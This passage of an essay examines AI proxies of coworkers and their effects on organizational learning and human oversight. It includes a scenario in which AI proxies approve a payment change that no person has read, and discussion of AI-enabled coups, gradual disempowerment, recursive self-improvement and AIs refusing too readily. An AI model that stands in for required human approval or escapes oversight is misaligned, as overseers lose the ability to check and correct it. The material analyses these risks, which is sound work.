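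Much of this evidence is self-reported. Message records would be better evidence, particularly if a firm introduced proxies in stages. It could give them to half of its teams in January and the rest in July, and compare how often people in the two halves ask colleagues for help between those months. The firm should separately count questions that lead someone to change a plan, because a fall in those would be much more worrying than a fall in requests for a file name. It would also need to count spoken questions in some teams, since people may switch from messaging to talking.

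### A direct test

None of these experiments tests whether a named colleague's proxy catches planted errors as well as the real person does. Hu and colleagues' workshops on clones of managers are closer to the subject, but they recorded people's hopes and fears. It is reasonable to expect less checking in some firms that treat AI systems as employees, given Wiles and colleagues' results, and somewhat fewer requests for help, given Chow and colleagues' results. Neither study shows how large a proxy's effect would be, or whether the proxy would catch enough mistakes to make up for it.

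Researchers could test this by giving engineers plans with planted faults and randomly assigning each plan to one of four arrangements:

- The engineer consults the real expert.
- The engineer consults the expert's proxy.
- The engineer consults the proxy and can then contact the expert.
- The engineer gets the proxy's answers without the expert's name or manner, labelled as coming from an AI tool.

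The researchers would count the faults left in the final plan, regardless of who caught the others. Some faults should appear in the expert's records and some should depend on facts only he knows, because a test with only documented faults would favour the proxy. The researchers should also include plans without faults, so that people can't do well by objecting to everything, and record whether the engineer checked anything herself.

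With 100 faulty plans in each arrangement, the test could detect a large difference, such as 30% of faults remaining in one and 50% in another, but would probably miss a small one. The real experts would have to answer questions about at least 100 faulty plans, and up to 100 more if engineers always contacted them after asking the proxy. If five experts, each with their own proxy, split this work, it would take each of them a few hours.

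Comparing the second and fourth arrangements would show how the expert's name affects people's checking. If engineers leave fewer faults when the same advice comes without his name, the firm could keep the information from his records and present it as the output of an ordinary AI tool.

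## Does the organization still learn from its mistakes?

A firm could run that experiment, find that its proxies catch many planted faults, and still make the same kinds of mistake every year. Organizational learning is lasting change in what an organization knows or does as a result of experience. To learn from a mistake, people have to catch it, find a better alternative to whatever produced it, and make the change.

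### Fixing a mistake and fixing the rule behind it

A thermostat set to 68 degrees turns the heat on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) uses this example to explain single-loop learning, in which people correct errors without questioning the policy they are following. In double-loop learning, they also question the policy, which in this example means asking whether 68 degrees is the right setting.

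After the double charges in the timeout case, the engineer could put the timeout back to 10 seconds and correct the proxy's file, which would be single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would mean asking why two teams can change related settings without telling each other. The firm might then require both teams to approve such changes, or give each payment a unique number so that the bank ignores a repeat. Either change would also prevent double charges unrelated to this timeout.

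A proxy built from past decisions is well suited to single-loop learning because it can compare a new plan with the expert's existing rules. Correcting a proxy is also single-loop learning. When a user of COLLEAGUE.SKILL types "he would not say that", the standard is the expert's own judgment, which is taken as given, like a thermostat's 68-degree setting. If his judgment is wrong, the correction makes the proxy repeat his mistake more reliably.

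A proxy can still help people question a rule. Argyris points out that skilled people work from rules they hold rigidly and no longer notice, and that these rules usually become visible only after an error. A capability file puts some of them in writing, so a colleague can dispute them before anything goes wrong. The file may also preserve the reason for a rule. If it records that the expert chose the 10-second limit because of a contract that has since ended, the team can safely reconsider the limit.

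The profile *Chris Argyris* describes another distinction that Argyris and Donald Schön made, between the theory people say they follow and the one that governs what they do. A proxy's records may contain both. The expert's guidelines might require two reviewers for every payment change, while his messages show that he often approved changes with one. A proxy could point out the mismatch, but someone with authority would have to decide whether to change the guideline or the habit.

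An AI proxy might prevent an error without fixing the process that caused it. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) describes a patient whom staff prepared for a colonoscopy, at considerable cost and discomfort, before the specialist reviewed her case. The specialist then cancelled the procedure because the patient was not a suitable candidate. The mistake happened because existing information reached people too late, so a proxy with the specialist's criteria might have spared her the preparation. But unless somebody changed the order of the steps, the hospital would still prepare patients before the review and rely on the proxy to spot the unsuitable ones.

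A new system can also hide the problem it was meant to solve. Argyris advised a large newspaper whose top managers competed with one another. Most of them believed that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would reduce the rivalry. A year later some errors had disappeared, but the more difficult ones were hidden in the new system, and the rivalry was harder to deal with. Proxies could similarly hide a problem between two teams that rarely talk, because each team can get answers about the other's work without anyone asking why they don't talk. This is one consultant's account of one company, and according to the profile, Argyris and his associates did most of the research on his theories.

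### Where an organization gets better ideas

To change a rule for the better, an organization needs people who don't already agree with it. The organization theorist James March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, built a simple computer model that shows why. It works as follows:

1. Reality consists of 30 facts, each of which is randomly either 1 or −1.
2. Each of 50 people starts with random beliefs about these facts: 1, −1 or 0, which means no opinion.
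3. The organization has a "code", meaning its procedures, norms, rules and forms. The code starts with no opinion on anything.
4. In each period, if the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, the person adopts the code's opinion with probability p₁.
5. The code also changes. On each fact, it may adopt the majority view of the people who are right about more facts than the code is. The parameter p₂ sets how readily it does so.

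Let k be the number of these better-informed people who disagree with the code about a fact, minus the number who agree with it. If k is positive, the chance that the code changes in a given period is 1 − (1 − p₂)^k. Otherwise the code stays the same. The table shows what happens when the code is wrong, there are five better-informed people, and p₂ is 0.5.

| Disagree with the code | Agree with the code | Chance the code corrects itself |
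|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 0% |

The code can no longer improve once two of the four dissenters conform. If each person has a 10% chance of conforming in each period, the chance that all four still disagree after one period is about two in three. If each person's chance of conforming is 90%, it falls to one in 10,000.

In a stable world with no turnover, everyone in the model eventually holds the same beliefs as the code, whether or not those beliefs are right. March found that organizations end up knowing the most when people conform slowly and the code learns quickly from them. When people conform quickly, the organization does better if the code learns slowly.

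A mixture of fast and slow learners also learns more than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners contribute most of the improvement but the fast learners get most of the benefit, so, as March notes, individuals have no obvious reason to be slow. Someone who adopts the code quickly usually becomes better informed, because the code is more accurate than the average person.

Turnover can help for the same reason. In March's model, newcomers arrive with random beliefs and know less on average than the people they replace. But when people conform quickly, moderate turnover still makes the organization's code more accurate, because some newcomers are right about things that everyone else has wrong. Turnover makes the code less accurate when people conform slowly, because the organization already has enough variety in its beliefs.

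March also simulated a changing reality, in which each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in every period. Without turnover, the code became more accurate at first, then declined until it was no better than chance, because everyone agreed and nobody was left to correct it. When each person had a 10% chance of being replaced in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

### Putting proxies into the model

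*Knowledge Activation* (2026) applies March's ideas to packages of written know-how that AI agents use, which are similar to a COLLEAGUE.SKILL file. It treats these packages as exploitation, March's term for using and refining what an organization already knows. March contrasts this with exploration, the search for something better. An organization that exploits too much can fall into a competency trap, where it becomes more efficient at an inferior way of working.

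The paper proposes three ways to keep exploration going. An agent falls back on its general reasoning when no package covers a task, it gets more freedom when mistakes would do little harm, and groups of practitioners write new packages from their own experience. The fallback would not have helped in the timeout case, because the records contained an answer, although it was out of date. Practitioners who write new packages could correct the old answer if they still notice when it fails.

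The rest of the comparison is an interpretation, since March wrote long before proxies existed. A proxy of a respected expert could act as part of the code. New engineers would ask it dozens of questions in their first month and adopt its answers, which would raise p₁. They would become competent sooner, and the firm would benefit almost at once, but it would be worse off later, when it needed someone who had not learned to do things the expert's way.

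But a proxy could act as a slow learner. If an engineer once objected to automatic retries and later gave in, a proxy with her old messages could still raise the objection. Proxies of people who disagree would preserve more variety of opinion than a single official assistant that blends their views into one answer. A firm would lose this advantage if it edited each proxy to match company policy.

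Proxies might also help the organization learn faster from its employees (a higher p₂), because managers could search many employees' records for ideas that work better than the official procedure. In March's model, this faster learning helps most when employees conform slowly. If proxies also make employees conform faster, the organization could settle sooner on less accurate beliefs. A simple precaution is to have new employees write down how they would do a task, and why, before they ask the proxy, and to have someone read the answers that differ from the expert's.

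March's model leaves out a great deal. The people in it never observe reality directly or learn from one another, whereas staff at a real firm hear complaints from customers who are charged twice. The model can show how too much agreement might stop an organization from improving, but not how quickly that would happen in a firm with proxies.

Later simulations have added machine-learning systems that learn alongside people. These systems could reduce an organization's need for people to explore, and relying on them could help when conditions changed quickly. People's adjustments to the systems mostly helped but sometimes did harm. However, the simulated systems learned from data about the world, while a proxy learns from one person's records.

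Theory and case studies also differ on how AI affects organizational learning in general. In *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) argue that rich organizational learning depends on people developing diverse ways of acting, and that this could change when machine learning makes the decisions. NYU Stern's *Why Most Organizations Aren't Getting Value from Generative AI* describes research by Batia Wiesenfeld and Katherine Kellogg at a healthcare system that adopted generative AI early. They found that the technology can greatly expand organizational learning by giving people new ways to find, create and share knowledge. Neither work is about AI proxies of colleagues.

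### Copies of people who have left

According to People's Daily's *Clones de IA generan debate sobre ética en el trabajo* (2026), a video-game media company in Shandong, China, trained a digital avatar on the working habits and conversations of an employee who had resigned, with that person's consent. Computer screens at the company displayed the message "Hello, I am the digital avatar of the former employee." An anonymous source at the company said the avatar could answer routine questions, organize spreadsheets, prepare presentations and send calendar invitations, but admitted that it was not as smart as the real worker.

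Organizations forget, which gives them good reason to want such copies. Linda Argote, who also worked on the radio experiments, studied this forgetting with other colleagues in wartime shipyards and pizza franchises. They compared how much old and recent production experience helped productivity, and found that knowledge gained from experience faded quickly. If a team lost 10% of its know-how each month and learned nothing new, it would have 28% left after a year.

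A proxy can slow this loss for anything that people wrote down. It is particularly useful for the history of a decision, such as why the team rejected a supplier in 2024, because that answer does not go out of date. Advice about what to do now can become outdated. With March's 2% chance of a fact reversing in each period, a file that was completely right at the start and never updated would be right about 83% of facts after 10 periods and 68% after 25, compared with 50% for random guessing.

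Once the expert has left, a colleague can edit the file his proxy uses, but the proxy then gives the colleague's opinion under the expert's name. A firm could avoid this by dividing the file on the expert's last day. His past decisions and reasons would stay under his name, dated and unedited. His current recommendations would become team procedures, which his successor could change without asking what he would have thought.

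A proxy can also reduce the benefit of hiring someone new. In March's model, turnover improves the code because recruits think differently, and he warns that recruits who are already close to the code improve it much less. A successor who learns the job from the previous expert's proxy may become that kind of recruit within weeks. If the firm uses the proxy instead of hiring a successor, it gets no new ideas from the vacancy. But a team with constant turnover probably has plenty of variety and too little memory, so it has more to gain from a proxy.

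Some employees may keep useful knowledge out of their copies. People's Daily reports that some Chinese companies require employees to submit their know-how as AI skills. In response, AI product manager Deng Xiaoxian created an "anti-distillation" tool that removes the important knowledge from a skill file but leaves it looking complete and professional. China Daily tested the tool on a file that included advice to open a feature by placing a character in a specific scene with some action. The tool replaced this with a statement that an opening can take different forms, depending on the effect the writer wants.

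Argyris suggested in 1982 that people who feel an information system treats them unjustly may withhold information or send doctored information upward. A firm that copies its staff against their wishes may therefore get a worse record than it had before, and may not find out until the copied employee has left. The Shandong employee consented, which is one reason to expect that copy to be more useful than a compulsory one.

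### Experts who hear less and juniors who practise less

An expert who still works at the firm may learn less when colleagues ask the expert's AI proxy instead. Each question is a small piece of evidence about what is going wrong there, and it helps the expert keep track of who knows what. One question about payment timeouts may mean nothing, but several in a month suggest that the bank has a problem.

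Suppose five engineers run into slow payments in the same month, and the payments expert would recognize the pattern after hearing from three of them. If all five ask him, he will notice it. If each has only a 25% chance of asking him instead of his proxy, the chance that he hears from at least three is about 10%, so the underlying problem will probably continue even though every engineer gets an answer.

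Software can repair some of this loss. A proxy system could count questions by topic and notify the expert that five people had asked about slow payments, which would take him much less time than reading every conversation. It could even find a pattern that no person would have noticed, for example if the five engineers had each asked a different colleague. The counts have to include questions that the proxy answered confidently, because several easy questions can share an unusual cause.

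Junior staff may also lose practice at questioning experts. When a junior engineer asks why the limit is 10 seconds and the expert cannot remember, both may discover that the rule no longer has a purpose. The junior also learns that experts can be wrong and how to say so politely. In March's terms, newcomers are useful because their knowledge overlaps less with the organization's code (its accepted beliefs and practices), but that only helps if they speak up before they learn to agree with it.

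Nobody seems to have measured whether proxies make juniors less likely to challenge experts. Anderson's *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse*, based on simulations and interviews with people from junior developers to chief information officers, suggests that AI can make individuals more productive while weakening a team's knowledge, trust and coordination. It covers AI in general rather than proxies specifically. The gain to individuals is real. At Anthropic, for instance, the senior engineer who regretted getting fewer questions also thought juniors were learning faster.

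A firm could use a proxy to give juniors more practice at challenging experts. A junior could ask the expert's proxy to defend a rule, look for the weakest part of its answer, and then raise it with the expert. Shy people may find this easier than starting with the expert, but the organization's rule changes only if the expert or someone else with authority hears the objection.

### Why a fall in reported errors is hard to interpret

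Counting reported errors before and after a firm introduces proxies could be a misleading way to judge all this, and a hospital study that Amy Edmondson published in 1996 shows why. Her paper begins with a nurse who found a bag of the wrong drug hanging beside a heart-surgery patient. At least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient's care between the prescription and the discovery.

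Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership and relationships to have fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes how she tested this. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units by reading charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors and potential errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. In a separate survey, 159 staff answered questions about leadership and teamwork.

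Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher rates of detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74. Edmondson attributes this to people in these units being more willing to report mistakes, an idea close to what she later called psychological safety. Two details support her explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only because staff volunteered them, and 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the charts. Harm from drugs that did not involve human error was unrelated to leadership.

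With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be partly chance. The study also cannot show that the better-led units made fewer mistakes, because nobody knows how many errors went undetected. But a second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error rates, ranked the units by openness, and the ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from a punitive unit: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

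A fall in reported errors after an organization adopts proxies would be ambiguous for the same reason. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways reports could fall from 40 to 28.

| | Errors made | Share reported | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before proxies | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| People make fewer errors | 70 | 40% | 28 |
| People report fewer of them | 100 | 28% | 28 |
| People make more errors and report far fewer | 140 | 20% | 28 |

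Proxies could lower or raise the number of errors people report. Good advice from a proxy would prevent some errors, leaving fewer to report. But reports could also fall because an engineer who discovers her own mistake while talking to a proxy may fix it quietly, whereas a colleague might have told the rest of the team. Reports could rise for a good reason if people who are afraid to ask a colleague learn from a proxy that something is wrong and then report it.

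A firm can get a better estimate by adding a second count that does not depend on people speaking up. Auditors could check a random sample of work from the same period for mistakes. If they find half of the errors people reported in that sample, they probably find about half of all the errors in it. The estimated total for the sample is therefore the number of errors people reported multiplied by the number auditors found, divided by the number on both lists. For example, if people reported 28 errors, auditors found 50 and 14 were on both lists, the estimate is 100.

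This estimate is too low if the errors people report are also the easiest for auditors to find. It also misses errors that neither staff nor auditors could detect, such as a conflict with a fact nobody wrote down. Edmondson thought that most real organizations could not separate errors made from errors detected, so the firm should treat the result as a rough guide. It should start both counts several months before introducing proxies, and keep separate counts for each team. A firm-wide average could hide one team that has become more careful and another that has stopped reporting its mistakes.

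## What follows for human oversight in institutions that work through AI?

Human oversight is the ability of people to understand, question, correct or stop what an AI system does. In most organizations, the person who can stop something is often not the one who has noticed a reason to stop it. Auditors who find an unreported mistake, for example, still need someone with the power to act on it. At NASA, Linda Ham could have asked for pictures of the shuttle's wing, while Rodney Rocha knew why the engineers needed them.

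An overseer has to be able to question colleagues as well as the AI system. If she questions only the system, everything she learns about its work comes from the system itself. A colleague can tell her that its answer is wrong, or that she has asked it about the wrong thing. Colleagues also have to be able to question her, because she can misjudge when to stop the system. If AI proxies take over those conversations, she could end up questioning, and being questioned by, only AI systems.

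### Three names on one change

Suppose the online shop now lets an AI agent maintain its payment service. The shop requires every change to have a comment from someone who knows the service and an endorsement from a manager. One Friday the engineer asks the agent to reduce failed payments. The agent finds that the bank responds slowly in the evenings and drafts a change that raises the timeout from 10 seconds to 30.

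The payments expert is on leave, so the agent sends the draft to his proxy. The proxy finds a message he wrote two years ago and comments that 30 seconds has worked well before. The manager is in meetings all afternoon, so her proxy responds for her. The proxy finds that she wants fewer failed payments this quarter and nearly always approves what the expert supports, so it endorses the change. The software counts one comment and one endorsement, and the new setting goes live at four o'clock.

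| Name in the record | What the record shows | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Submitted the change | Asked for fewer failed payments, but has not opened the draft |
| The payments expert | Reviewed it | Wrote a message two years ago about an earlier version of the service |
| The manager | Endorsed it | Set a target for the quarter and approved other changes |

Nobody has read the change at any step. Somebody still could have until the manager's proxy endorsed it, because the software would have waited. The proxy removed the last point at which the process depended on a person.

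Each name on the record also weakened the next check. The manager's proxy treated the comment from the expert's proxy as the expert's own support. The manager might have done the same if she had glanced at the change herself, since the expert was listed as having reviewed it. The agent and both proxies may also run on the same model, so they could miss the same errors. When customers complain about double charges, the expert will return from leave to find himself on record as approving the change that caused them.

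Nobody broke a rule, because the shop had asked for a comment and an endorsement but never specified that a person must supply them. More honest wording in the record would have helped, such as "Comment by the expert's proxy, based on a message from two years ago. He has not seen this change." Anyone who read that would have known the change still needed a reviewer.

Putting one person back into the chain would not guarantee catching the mistake, because the manager may never have heard of the checkout page's 15-second limit. But she could have asked who had looked at the change, and after hearing the answer she would have gone to the expert or the checkout team.

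### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers human oversight in Article 14, and the current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people's credit. Providers have to design these systems so that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do the overseeing must be able to:

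- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 adds that an organization using such a system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

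These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

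A payment timeout is not on the Act's high-risk list, so Article 14 would not have required anyone to read the engineer's change. But suppose the shop also uses AI to rank job applicants and makes its recruitment manager responsible for overseeing it, and her proxy confirms the rankings while she is on holiday. No court seems to have ruled on such a case, but the wording is quite clear. A proxy is not a natural person, however closely it matches one, so one AI system would be checking another with no human oversight of either.

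By contrast, nothing in Article 14 prevents the recruitment manager from using other software, such as a proxy, to help her decide. She could ask a former colleague's proxy what tends to go wrong with these rankings, which might help her interpret them. It is less clear how much she can leave to the proxy. If its answer is "this looks fine" and she approves each ranking five seconds later, a person has made the decision, but she is hardly monitoring the system for anomalies. She could also come to rely too much on the proxy as well as the rankings. The Act requires that she be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI output, but this does not ensure that she resists it.

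Article 14's rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, comes closest to requiring colleagues who can disagree. An organization may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum work. One person and a colleague's proxy would not be enough. Two people who each read the same proxy's opinion first might satisfy the wording, but they would be less independent than two people who looked at the images before reading anything.

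### Companies where AI helps to build AI

Oversight by colleagues matters most at the companies that build AI, because AI does a growing share of their work and a mistake in one model can affect the next. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (also reported in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

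METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff over about 11 weeks that autumn. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Its researchers believed that much of the speedup came from AI's help.

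METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. When so much evidence must stay confidential, the public depends more on people inside the company to ask one another awkward questions.

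In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. In this process, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Oversight is needed, he writes, because companies are still uncertain about alignment, meaning whether AI systems will pursue the goals people intend. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company fears that occasional alignment failures could build up, becoming more frequent and less well understood, and eventually escape human control.

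No AI company seems to have announced proxies of its safety reviewers. But a busy company could drift into an approval process like the shop's, with reviewers' names on decisions they never saw. It would then lose some of the oversight that Kaplan considers necessary, though its records would look the same as before.

### How well can a model stand in for a safety reviewer?

A safety reviewer's work includes deciding which research is worth doing, and it can take years to find out whether such a decision was right. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make these choices as experienced researchers do. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and recruited ten researchers to score them. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals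 in which a researcher had strongly preferred one proposal over the other.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the model got about 37% of the way from chance to the human estimate. With only 92 pairs, the model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 75%. Most other models scored close to chance.

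Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

These scores are limited evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model used little computation and could not search the web. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports better results on a different kind of research judgment. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of next step matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

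In one part of the experiment, Baig and colleagues came close to building a reviewer's proxy by showing models examples of the researchers' past preferences before asking them to predict new ones. The examples helped some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples crudely, for instance by checking which techniques a researcher liked. A proxy that worked this way might approve a weak proposal for using the reviewer's favourite method and reject a good one that might have changed her mind.

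Reversing the order of two proposals, which should not matter, also changed the probability that a model gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points. A company could ask a reviewer's proxy every question with the options in both orders and ignore its preference whenever the answer changed.

The way a proposal is written could also mislead a proxy or a hurried person. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals by six language models with papers that researchers published in 2026. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals lower, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. A reviewer who judges by polish would miss much of what is wrong with the AI proposals.

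The researchers' own disagreements show what a conversation can add. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference matched those of two others who had not taken part in the same discussion:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any level | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not make the researchers agree more with outsiders. Agreement rose only for judgments they felt strongly confident about, and there were so few of these that the rise could be partly chance. A company might get more from asking reviewers to talk and then state how sure they are than from adding another meeting.

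Recordings of the discussions show why people had disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A proxy could help with both, for example by pointing to the paragraph someone had overlooked or to a similar project from two years ago. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. A proxy could report what the reviewer had thought about such questions before, but letting it decide them for her would be much riskier.

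Until tests show that a colleague's AI proxy rejects the proposals the colleague would reject, reviewers should treat the proxy's opinion as a reason to investigate and never count it as the colleague's vote.

### What happens when an institution needs fewer people

Even if each proxy did its job well, an institution that relied on people less might gradually serve them less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes this argument about society as a whole. People influence governments, companies and culture partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without them. A state funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and a company that needs skilled staff has a reason to listen to their complaints.

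As AI replaces human work and thought, that second kind of influence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the effects could reinforce one another. A company that depends less on its workers could use its wealth to influence politics, and the resulting laws could make workers matter even less. Even if no AI system seizes power, people could lose influence through many small changes that each seemed sensible at the time, until they could no longer reverse the process.

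Proxies would be a small part of such a change, but the same reasoning applies inside a firm. If the payments expert is the only person who understands the payment service, his manager has to take his objections seriously. Once a proxy can answer most questions about it, she needs him less and can ignore his objections more often. He might notice as many mistakes as before but have less success getting anyone to act on them.

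Critics can point out that people often keep influence without being useful to an institution. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote, and governments are wary of cutting their pensions. Shareholders and people who can sue a company have influence over its managers even if the managers do not depend on their labour. AI might also help ordinary people follow what institutions are doing and organize against it. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make resistance difficult, because organizations that keep people involved could fall behind faster ones that do not.

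The argument describes a way things could go wrong but does not establish how likely that is. The example of retired people is also limited. Their votes count because officials, judges and police officers carry out the results, and most of those people are still at work. If AI took over those jobs, the protection would depend on how the AI systems behaved and who controlled them.

### Staff who can refuse

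Leaders who want to seize power illegally have needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and technicians, who could refuse, delay or warn others. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry that a leader with AI systems loyal to him would need the help of far fewer people. They recommend, among other things, that developers train AI systems not to assist coups, check them for hidden loyalties and avoid giving a few people exclusive access to the most powerful ones.

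The more employees an illegal plan needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse or report it. Suppose a plan needs ten employees, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If AI does eight of the jobs and always complies, only two people are left and the chance falls to 19%.

The same check works on a smaller scale when a manager wants to hide a bad safety test. A reviewer can refuse to sign, resign or go to a regulator. Her proxy could state an objection, but it has no job to resign from, and the manager may be able to edit its files or switch it off. A proxy can also weaken the reviewer's own protest. If she resigns, the company normally loses her knowledge when it badly needs it, but with her proxy it can go on using that knowledge for the project she objected to. Employees could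 reasonably ask for a contract under which their proxy stops working on a project when they withdraw from it.

People are not a dependable check either. Most of the employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed had stayed silent about an important concern at least once. AI systems have no career to protect, so a developer might be able to train them to refuse illegal orders more consistently than frightened staff would. If each of the eight AI workers independently had a 10% chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal at the firm would return to 65%. But if they all run on one model, they may all refuse or all comply, and would then add only about as much protection as one more person, raising the chance to 27%.

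Refusal can also do harm, since an employee may be mistaken about the law or block a legitimate decision for selfish reasons. AI systems that refused too readily would cause similar problems in many places at once. There is a case for keeping some people in these jobs even if their judgment is no better than a model's, because different people have different reasons to object, and no single change to a file or a training method can remove all of those reasons.

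### More changes than people can read

The opposing case starts from the strain that human oversight is already under. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because AI agents produce changes faster than people can read them. A rule that a person must approve everything may therefore lead people to approve changes they have not read. One response, described by The Next Web, is an automated Claude reviewer that now checks every code change at Anthropic before it becomes part of the company's software. It would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, which is useful but still leaves about two-thirds undetected.

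Suppose a manager has five hours to deal with 100 changes, ten of which are faulty. A three-minute look catches 10% of the faults she is shown, while a 15-minute review catches 60%. Proxies of her colleagues could read everything first and pick out the 20 changes that worry them most. If six of the ten faults are among those 20, the results would be as follows:

| How she spends five hours | Faults in what she reads | Faults she catches |
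|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes on each of the 100 changes | 10 | 1 |
| 15 minutes on each of 20 random changes | 2 | 1.2 |
| 15 minutes on each of the 20 changes the proxies picked | 6 | 3.6 |

With these invented numbers, approving everything quickly is the worst use of her time, and the proxies triple the number of faults that a careful review finds. Proxies could also widen consultation, because an agent could send a draft to the proxies of 30 people across the company in seconds, while hardly anyone would ask 30 real colleagues about a timeout. The expert's proxy had no information about the checkout page. Priya runs that page, so her proxy would be more likely to mention the 15-second limit.

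The other 80 changes would go live without a human reading them, which is acceptable only if the firm chooses them deliberately. It should decide in advance which kinds of change always need human review, such as those that affect payments, personal data or safety, even if the proxies don't flag them. A named manager should be accountable for the rule that lets the rest through. She should also use a few of her 20 reviews to check a random sample of unflagged changes, so she can find out what the proxies miss.

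When a change needs a person's approval, only that person should be able to give binding approval, from their own account. Proxies could comment without limit, with a label showing that the colleagues they represent had not seen the draft. The approver would add a sentence on what they had checked and whom they had asked. In the timeout case, the manager would have read in one comment that 30 seconds was fine and in another that there was a 15-second limit. She could then have phoned Priya, who might have known about other changes that nobody had written down.

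A named approver can still approve without thinking. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers who knew they were looking for errors missed more than half of them. Anthropic found that its staff usually supervised Claude's work actively in 2025, especially when a mistake would be serious, but they had fewer AI-written changes to supervise then than they do now. A firm can test how carefully its approvers read by telling them it will include a few harmless faulty changes each month, then withdrawing any they approve before those changes take effect. A manager who approves most of the faulty changes probably needs more time for each change or fewer changes to review.
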